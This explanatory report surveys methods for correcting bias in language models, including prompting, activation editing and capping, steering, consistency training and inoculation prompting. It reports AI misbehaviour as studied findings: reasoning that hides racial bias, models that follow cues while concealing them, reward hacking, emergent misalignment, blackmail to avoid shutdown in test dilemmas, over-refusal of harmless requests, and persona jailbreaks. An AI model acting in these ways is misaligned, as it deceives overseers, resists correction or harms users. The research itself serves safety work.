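No single instruction was reliably best. One prohibited both discriminating against disadvantaged groups and favouring them. With company details in the prompt, Mistral's racial gap was 4 points under that instruction, compared with 13 to 15 under the other three. But Gemini's gap under the same instruction was 11 points, close to its largest.

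Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also looked at 63 résumés for which a version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained to reason at length changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her long experience and engineering degree, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, citing an outdated format and too much government work. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, so a manager who reviewed them one at a time would probably miss the bias.

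Other hiring studies had similar results. In the Japanese experiment, telling the model to ignore name and gender reduced the advantage of female names by only 0.02 points, which was not significant. However, Hoffstedde and colleagues tried just one wording. Gerszberg and colleagues tested two instructions, and neither consistently produced less gender bias than the original prompt.

One likely reason is that a model can't work out how it would have answered without the information. When Christian and Mazor asked GPT-4.1 to estimate this, its answers differed from those it gave without the information by an average distance of 9.24, more than under any other instruction. Methods that add a checking step, such as DeFrame, can do better than an instruction alone, but they also depend on the model's judgement of its own answers.

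### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the signal of race from a model's activations instead of asking the model to ignore race. Their method, affine concept editing, is a form of steering with four steps.

1. Run the model on short invented decision scenarios in which names and other details suggest a person's race and gender. At each layer, average the activations separately for white and Black people, and for men and women.

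2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. Divide each number in the result by its usual spread, so that a few naturally large activations don't dominate, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives a *whitened direction*, **u**, for race and another for gender.

3. Project each group's average onto **u**, which gives its position along that direction, and take the midpoint, *b*.

4. While the model reads a real résumé, shift each activation **v** to the midpoint, at every layer and every token:

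**v**′ = **v** − Σ (⟨**v**, **u**⟩ − *b*)**u**

Here ⟨**v**, **u**⟩ is the activation's position along **u**, and the sum covers race and gender. Suppose the two racial groups have average positions of 6 and 2, so the midpoint is 4. The edit moves an activation at 7 down by 3 and one at 1 up by 3. Both end at 4 (exactly, if the race and gender directions are at right angles), and later layers can no longer use that direction to tell them apart.

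A simpler edit would set the position to 0, but 0 may be far from any value the model normally produces. In early trials, this edit left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The researchers applied the method to four open models. Average gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5, including when General Motors' description was combined with the "top 10%" rule. The method also worked when college clues signalled race, although the directions came from scenarios that signalled it in other ways. A company can use the method against both dispositional and conditional biases if it can access the model's activations, which customers of most commercial models can't do.

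The averages slightly overstate how well the correction worked, because gaps in opposite directions under different instructions partly cancel. With the short legal reminder, for example, Mistral favoured Black candidates by 14 points before editing. After editing, it accepted 67 of 222 white candidates and 60 of 222 Black ones, a gap of 3 points in favour of white candidates. With so few candidates, some of these reversals could be due to chance.

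Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. A less obvious drawback is that editing can change how many people the model accepts, so an employer would have to reset its hiring threshold. With Meta's description, Gemma 3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose from 54% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain this one, because acceptance rose for both groups, from 48% to about 67% for white candidates and from 59% to about 67% for Black candidates.

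### Whether one direction means one cause

A single set of directions corrected the gaps that appeared with different companies, selection rules and clues about race. This suggests that the model represents race in much the same way in all these contexts, and that each context changes how strongly the representation affects the decision. The representation itself must come from training.

The edit's success doesn't show that the bias has a single trained cause, because blocking information about race should stop any bias that depends on it, just as deleting the name does. If a prompt told the model to prefer white candidates, the edit might well stop the model from following that instruction too, even though the prompt would have caused the bias. Testing this would show how much we can infer about causes from the edit's success. Until someone does, the consistent direction of the gaps remains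 the better evidence for a trained tendency.

### Activation capping

Affine editing changes every activation, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Lu and colleagues developed a more selective method, *activation capping*, to stop models drifting away from their usual assistant persona. It uses the Assistant Axis, on which a low position means that the model is closer to playing a character:

**h** ← **h** − **v** · min(⟨**h**, **v**⟩ − τ, 0)

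Here **h** is the activation, **v** is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula raises it to τ. This invented example compares three ways of steering.

| Original position | Adding 4 | Affine editing to 8 | Capping at a minimum of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
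| 12 | 16 | 8 | 12 |

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) studies models that cheat on tests of their work. It argues that capping activations may disturb a model less than adding a fixed amount to them, because a cap acts only when activations have moved into an unwanted range.

To set τ, Lu and colleagues recorded positions for 912,000 replies, some in character and some not. They tried τ at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these positions, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. Capping one layer wasn't enough, so they capped eight of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80.

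Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used an assigned persona to get around safety training. Performance held up on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the models gave harmful replies to 65% to 89% of such prompts, so a 60% cut would still leave harmful replies to roughly a quarter to a third of them.

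The researchers picked the best of many settings using these same tests, which tends to make the result look better than it is. They then checked the chosen settings on a few long conversations, where capping stopped the models from encouraging delusions and social isolation. They didn't test reasoning models or the largest commercial ones.

They also didn't measure social bias. Capping might reduce a bias that appears when a model slips into a character, but it should do little about a bias in the assistant persona itself. The hiring models were probably acting as ordinary assistants when they favoured some candidates, so capping could leave that gap unchanged.

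### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering compared

A few studies have compared these methods with one another and with *fine-tuning*, which is further training on chosen examples. Their results differ on which works best.

In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to give models five personality traits, one at a time, and recorded the side effects. The table shows averages over the five traits for Gemma 2 2B, a very small model. The last column is the average size of the change in stereotyping on BBQ, in either direction.

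| Method | Gain in expressing the trait (0–1 scale) | Change in MMLU | Shift in BBQ bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 0.69 | −7 points | 2.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.74 | −7 points | 12.9 |
| Steering | 0.39 | −26 points | 17.7 |

Steering looks worst on every measure, possibly because it was applied too strongly. Steering towards agreeableness lowered the MMLU score by 45 points, which would bring even a model that scored 70% down to 25%, the score expected from guessing among the four options. Steering towards agreeableness and towards neuroticism also shifted the BBQ score by exactly the same amount, −29.7, which could happen if the model's answers no longer depended on the questions. The paper gives no steering results for its second model, Llama 3 8B.

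Steering worked best in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which tested six larger open models. Given a text in African American English, the models tended to choose a continuation in standard English, and on average they matched the dialect 38% of the time. Putting more weight on the context during word choice raised this to 43%, fine-tuning to 48%, and steering to 60%. Prompting was weaker than steering on every measure of bias. Steering barely changed how often the models matched standard English, though it made one model, Phi-3, 19% worse at predicting standard text on the study's measure.

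The dialect researchers set the steering strength for each model on separate data, weighing bias against fluency. This may explain much of the contrast with Gemma 2 2B. But all their test data came from one collection of tweets, so the study doesn't show that the correction would work on job applications or medical questions.

Whether steering or fine-tuning better corrects belief bias in judging arguments depends on the language. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models on accuracy, with a penalty for this bias. With Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning beat steering in English (98.6 against 95.0) and in languages with little training text (70.1 against 65.3). In other widely used languages, steering was slightly ahead (85.4 against 84.6). Steering also damaged factual knowledge as it suppressed the content of the text, which would be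 acceptable in a tool that only checks logic but not in a general assistant.

The choice therefore depends on access and on the kind of bias. Someone who controls only the prompt should remove or redact text before trying instructions. Someone with access to the weights can test steering first, because it is easy to reverse, and compare it with fine-tuning on the same task.

### Checking a correction

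A correction can work in the contexts its designers used and fail elsewhere. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that steering shifted Llama 3.3 70B's answers to a personality questionnaire, but other text in the prompt could easily override the effect. A tester should therefore set some contexts aside before building the correction and use them only for the final check. Karvonen and Marks came close to this by taking their directions from invented scenarios and testing them on real résumés with company descriptions.

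The tester should also check whether the correction has created a bias in the opposite direction. Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants in a scholarship decision. When they told it to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race or gender, it favoured female applicants more strongly than it had favoured male ones. In a separate test of 60 personal disputes, GPT-4.1 tended to side with the user, but an instruction not to be sycophantic made it side against the user.

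The wording of an instruction can determine how far it overcorrects a bias. In the pronoun test by Sivakumar and colleagues, a prompt that reversed job stereotypes for everybody led to 80% accuracy on sentences that fitted the usual stereotype and 95% on those that contradicted it. With a prompt that reversed them for most people, the figures were 95% and 97%.

An average can hide this kind of reversal. In this invented example, a positive gap favours group 1 and a negative gap favours group 2.

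| Context | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Used to build the correction | +8 | 0 |
| New context A | +9 | +5 |
| New context B | +7 | −5 |

The average gap after correction is zero, but applicants in both new contexts still face a gap of 5 points. The tester should report the gap for each context separately, with its direction and a confidence interval.

A small gap in acceptance rates between groups is not useful if the model has stopped judging applicants. For example, a model that rejects everybody has a gap of zero. The tester should also check the overall acceptance rate and confirm that the model still rates stronger résumés above weaker ones.

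Correcting one bias may change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three open models and found that steering one often shifted several others. Sometimes steering behaviour A strengthened B, while steering B weakened A. Similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so developers can't rule them out by checking that two directions look unrelated. Developers who correct for racial bias therefore also need to test for changes in bias about age, religion and disability.

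## Correcting bias through training

Unlike prompt edits and steering, training changes the weights, so its effects carry over to every product that uses the model. A developer can train a model to lower a bias everywhere or to keep its answers the same when irrelevant context changes.

The two invented models have the same average gap but need different training. Model A had a gap of 5 to 7 points in all four contexts, while model B had gaps of 0, 1, 11 and 12. If a developer trained both to answer in every context as they do with the bare prompt, model B's gap would fall to 0, but model A's would settle at 6. Model A is already consistent, so only training that lowers the bias would help it. The choice of reference also matters, because training model B to match its answers in context 4 would give it a gap of 12 everywhere.

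### Consistency training

The second aim led to *consistency training*. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used it on models that change their answer because of a cue, such as a user's suggestion, and then write reasoning that never mentions the cue. Their recipe, BCT, has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question without a cue, and save its reasoning and answer, *y*.
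2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option, which gives a new prompt, *x*′.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce *y* when it reads *x*′.

The training minimises the loss −log P(*y* | *x*′, θ), which is small when the model is likely to give its original answer despite the cue. This doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Because the cue is random, it is sometimes right, so the model can't succeed by always rejecting the suggested option.

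Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 of these pairs, using only suggested answers as cues, and mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. The table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For answer position, it shows how often the model changed its choice when the options swapped places.

| Influence | Original model | Extra training without cues | BCT |
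|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Answer position | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight influences not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT reduced the bias it was trained to correct by 86% and the other biases by 37% on average. Some of this reduction came from further training of any kind, as the middle column shows. BCT hardly changed the tendency to favour answers in a particular position, perhaps because this bias involves no added text that the model could learn to ignore.

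Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a version that works on activations, called ACT. Its loss is

average over layers and tokens of ‖**h**(*x*′) − **h**₀(*x*)‖²

Here **h**(*x*′) is the activation that the prompt with the cue produces in the model being trained, and **h**₀(*x*) is the activation that the prompt without the cue produces in the original model. The average covers only the shared text at the end of both prompts, because training on every position made the model unstable.

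BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally, but BCT stopped more jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. On one benchmark, BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous. Averaged over two benchmarks, the BCT model answered 75.5% of those harmless requests and the ACT model answered 88.3%, while jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time against the BCT model and 38.1% of the time against the ACT model.

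### When the model stops mentioning the cue

BCT trains the model to reproduce a whole answer that never mentions a cue. The model could therefore learn to stop mentioning the cue while still following it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B. When a cue changed the answer, the BCT models mentioned the cue less often than the original models did.

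Their alternative, rate matching, rewards only the final choice. The model answers the same question many times with and without the cue, and each answer with the cue earns the reward

*r* = −(*p* − *p*₀)(*T* − *p*)

where *p* is the share of answers that follow the cue when it is present, *p*₀ is the share that match it by chance when it is absent, and *T* is 1 if this answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the shares are 40% and 5%. An answer that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14. When the shares are equal, every reward is zero and training stops pushing. The model may write whatever reasoning it likes.

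Rate matching reduced cue-following at least as much as BCT did on kinds of cue left out of training. It mostly preserved the model's mentions of the cue, though GPT OSS mentioned the trained cue less often. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with at least 2,000 for BCT. However, it used 128 answers to each of the two versions of a question, for a total of 16,384 answers.

Preserving those mentions matters for audits. The hiring models' explanations already left out race and gender, and a correction that trains models to hide other influences would make their written reasoning even less useful to a reviewer.

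### What consistency training fails to teach

A cue in a prompt can be correct, as when a doctor suggests the right diagnosis. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four consistency methods and found that correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. That loss is a drawback in a medical assistant, but not when the cue is a candidate's name, which should never affect the answer.

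The correction also depended on the cue's position. All the training prompts had the cue before the question. When the test prompts did too, every method removed 80% to 100% of the cases in which a wrong cue changed a correct answer. When the cue came after the answer options, ACT and a related method that works on attention removed only 14% to 28%. Rate matching in Llama depended much less on position.

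Gupta and colleagues also reset a few attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, to the values they had without the cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, so the pathway from cue to answer had survived. A tester who kept every cue in its training position would wrongly conclude that the bias was gone, because the model had become resistant only in some prompts.

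Results for wider generalisation are mixed. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to ignore biographical facts about Hitler in its prompt. With BCT, the model also stopped adopting 43 other personas from lists of facts. When users repeatedly rejected the model's answers, BCT nearly eliminated its distressed replies, but the three methods that work on internal activity made them more common.

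A bigger risk is that the model's own answers are a poor standard. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 models they had trained to misbehave. The methods usually reduced cheating on tasks but usually increased sycophancy. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs made a sycophantic model less sycophantic. Africa and Mani hypothesise that pressure to be consistent weakens intermittent faults and strengthens stable ones. This is a reason to measure the model's bias under the reference prompt before training it to copy its answers to that prompt. Irpan and colleagues took a similar precaution by keeping only examples where the model's original behaviour was safe.

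### Persona vectors

Fine-tuning for one purpose can also introduce a bias that nobody wanted. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, which can help to detect and limit such changes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to find one:

1. Give a language model a description of the trait, and have it write pairs of system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that suppresses it.
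2. Collect the target model's answers under both kinds of prompt.
3. Average the activations over each set of answers at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other.

The result is the persona vector, **v**, a difference of averages like the directions used in concept editing.

Projecting activations onto **v** just before the model answers gives a prediction of how strongly the trait will show. To track fine-tuning, a developer can run the same prompts through the model before and after, and measure

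shift = (average activation after − average activation before) · **v** / ‖**v**‖

A positive shift means training has moved the model towards the trait. The developer can use similar projections of individual training examples to find those likely to cause a shift and remove them before training.

Another option is *preventative steering*, which adds **v** to the activations during fine-tuning. Suppose the training data would normally move the model 3 units towards flattery. If steering supplies those 3 units, the weights barely need to change in that direction to fit the data. Once the steering stops after training, the model should flatter about as much as it did before.

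The protection from preventative steering can be quite weak. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data meant to make them sycophantic or prone to invent facts. The models scored 4% to 34% on the trained trait before fine-tuning, and 89% to 100% after fine-tuning without steering. With the strongest steering, scores still reached 28% to 76% for sycophancy and 70% to 95% for inventing facts.

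Steering also affected how often harmful requests succeeded. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering against invention reduced the success rate from 72% to 4%, possibly by undoing damage from the training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering against sycophancy raised the rate from 8% to 12%, but Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so this smaller change may be noise. General knowledge scores hardly moved, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both changes.

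To use the method on a social bias, a developer would first need a usable direction for that bias. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure fails to find one for some traits, though a vector from a related fine-tuned model can work instead.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting follows the same logic as preventative steering but needs only text. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns to use both Spanish and capitals. If every training example begins with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answers in English, often still in capitals, when that instruction is absent.

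The proposed explanation is that the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so the model can fit the examples by following the instruction, and training does less to make it use Spanish in general.

Tan and colleagues also applied the method to *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly elsewhere. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may start giving harmful advice about unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples nearly eliminated the wider harm, although the model still learned to write insecure code. A similar-looking prompt that did not mention the fault had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters. However, some prompts, such as "You write insecure code", could still bring back the wider misbehaviour.

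### How a fix can hide a bias

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in three common corrections: diluting bad training data with benign data, adding benign training afterwards, and inoculation. They counted how often models gave harmful or deceptive answers or claimed to be Hitler. They did not measure social bias, but their results still bear on whether a correction removes a tendency or only narrows the contexts in which it appears.

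| Correction | What they counted | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data with 20% insecure code and 80% benign chat (GPT-4o) | Misaligned answers | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 10,000 benign examples after training on insecure code (GPT-4o) | Misaligned answers | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Inoculation during training on facts about Hitler (GPT-4.1) | Answers that give the name Hitler | At most 1% in seven of ten runs | Nearly 100% |

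In the first two rows, the questions had nothing to do with code, but the cue was a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code in training. In the third row, the cue was the inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

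Later training removed most of the fault, while dilution left a much larger problem. After later training on 10,000 benign examples, only about one answer in 250 was misaligned, even with the cue.

Dilution can have this effect because a model can fit mixed data by learning to behave badly only in certain contexts. If the bad answers come with code and the good ones with ordinary chat, for example, it can learn to behave badly only around code. When all the examples are bad, the model gets no training to behave well elsewhere, and the fault spreads. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning produces both a general tendency and one tied to the training context, and that the corrections mainly reduce the general one, leaving a fault that depends on context.

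The same process might explain the hiring gaps. If developers used short, simple prompts to train models to be fair, the models could have learned to be fair mainly in prompts like those. Karvonen and Marks's experiment is consistent with this explanation but did not test it.

Much of the benefit remains, however. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier results in which GPT-4o, trained on undiluted insecure code, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time in general and 65% of the time with coding cues. If one prompt in 20 contained such a cue, the overall rate would be 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 65%, or about 22%. After dilution, it would be at most 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different set-ups. A company whose system prompt always asks for a Python string would still get misaligned answers about 22% of the time.

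Inoculation can make a fault stronger when the training prompt is present than it would have been without inoculation. Models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time, while inoculated models did so nearly 100% of the time when given their training prompt. The choice of prompt matters, since with another inoculation prompt, only prompts worded very similarly triggered the behavior.

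The results also depend on the training data. In an experiment with deliberately false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped in DeepSeek-V3.1. Anthropic has used inoculation while training Claude on its own answers, with written reasoning included. Dubiński and colleagues think this may be partly why Anthropic reported reductions of 75% to 90% in emergent misalignment.

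### Finding the cues and closing the gap

A tester can't try every cue, and a cue's wording doesn't reliably show whether it will work. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5 models on bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The 7B model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. The higher figure partly reflects instruction-following, since that prompt explicitly asks for malice, but less direct prompts also raised the rate.

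They then compared the activations that each test prompt produced with the average for the inoculated training examples. In the 7B model, this similarity correlated at 0.89 with how often a prompt brought back misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity of wording. In a simpler test with capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. The results don't show that similar activations cause the behaviour, but comparing activations takes little effort and can help choose which prompts to test first. It requires the weights and the training prompts, which usually only the developer has.

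O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid accidental cues by inventing a token with no existing meaning. Before post-training, they used 300 million tokens of documents to teach a 120-billion-parameter model that AI systems may behave unsafely only when the invented token is present. They then trained the model on risky advice with that token in the system prompt. When the token was absent, the model gave risky advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. Its average misalignment on other tests was 17%, compared with 41%.

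Ordinary inoculation prompting did better than the new method on risky advice and about as well on the other tests. The new method was also unreliable in smaller and larger models of the same family. Prompts resembling the training prompts still brought the behaviour back, so using a token without prior meaning doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will appear only when the token is present.

Two other approaches look more promising. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and reports that far fewer prompts bring back an unwanted trait without requesting it. Gautam and colleagues applied BCT after inoculation, training three models to answer under the inoculation prompt as they did without it. Misaligned answers under that prompt fell to near zero, and paraphrases and indirect cues also lost much of their effect. But developers must know a cue to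 train against it, and the position results show that a model can resist a cue in one place and follow it in another.

### How far character training generalises

A developer can try to give the model a fair character instead of correcting one bias at a time. *Character training* shapes a model's values and manner through post-training. If it generalised well, it could reduce biases in contexts nobody had thought to test.

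Some corrective training generalises. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero, though giving advice is quite different from acting in a dilemma. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

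Earlier training can also change how later training generalises. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of their intended behaviour, then gave them identical alignment training. Models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

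The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over to a different situation, but their direct training on test-like cases failed in the way Lindsey describes. Lindsey's statement summarizes experience at one company rather than an experiment, but it covers more than one kind of test. Neither source shows that character training removes a racial gap in hiring. A developer who tries it for that purpose should include reasons and varied situations in the training, then measure the gap with realistic prompts left out of the training.

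### Choosing a correction

The table matches results from the earlier tests with the correction to try first. More than one row can apply to the same model.

| Pattern in the tests | Likely case | Correction to try first | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bias goes when filler replaces a piece of text, and its direction follows what that text says | Context-induced bias | Delete, rewrite or redact the text, including stored notes | The full prompt that the software assembles |
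| The bias is similar in every context, including the bare prompt | Dispositional bias | Training that lowers the bias itself, or concept editing | Contexts and tasks left out of the correction |
| The bare prompt shows little bias, but many realistic contexts bring out a bias in the same direction | Conditional disposition | Consistency training towards the bare prompt, or concept editing | The triggering text in new wordings and positions |
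| Answers follow suggestions in either direction | General suggestibility | Consistency training, if suggestions should never count | Correct suggestions as well as wrong ones |
| After a fix, the bias returns when prompts resemble the training data | Conditional disposition that the fix left behind | Retraining an earlier version without the bad examples, or consistency training on the known cue | Training prompts, their paraphrases and their opposites |
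| The score depends on answer order, the direction of the scale or the presence of filler | Artefact of the test | A better test, with no change to the model | The new score in several contexts |
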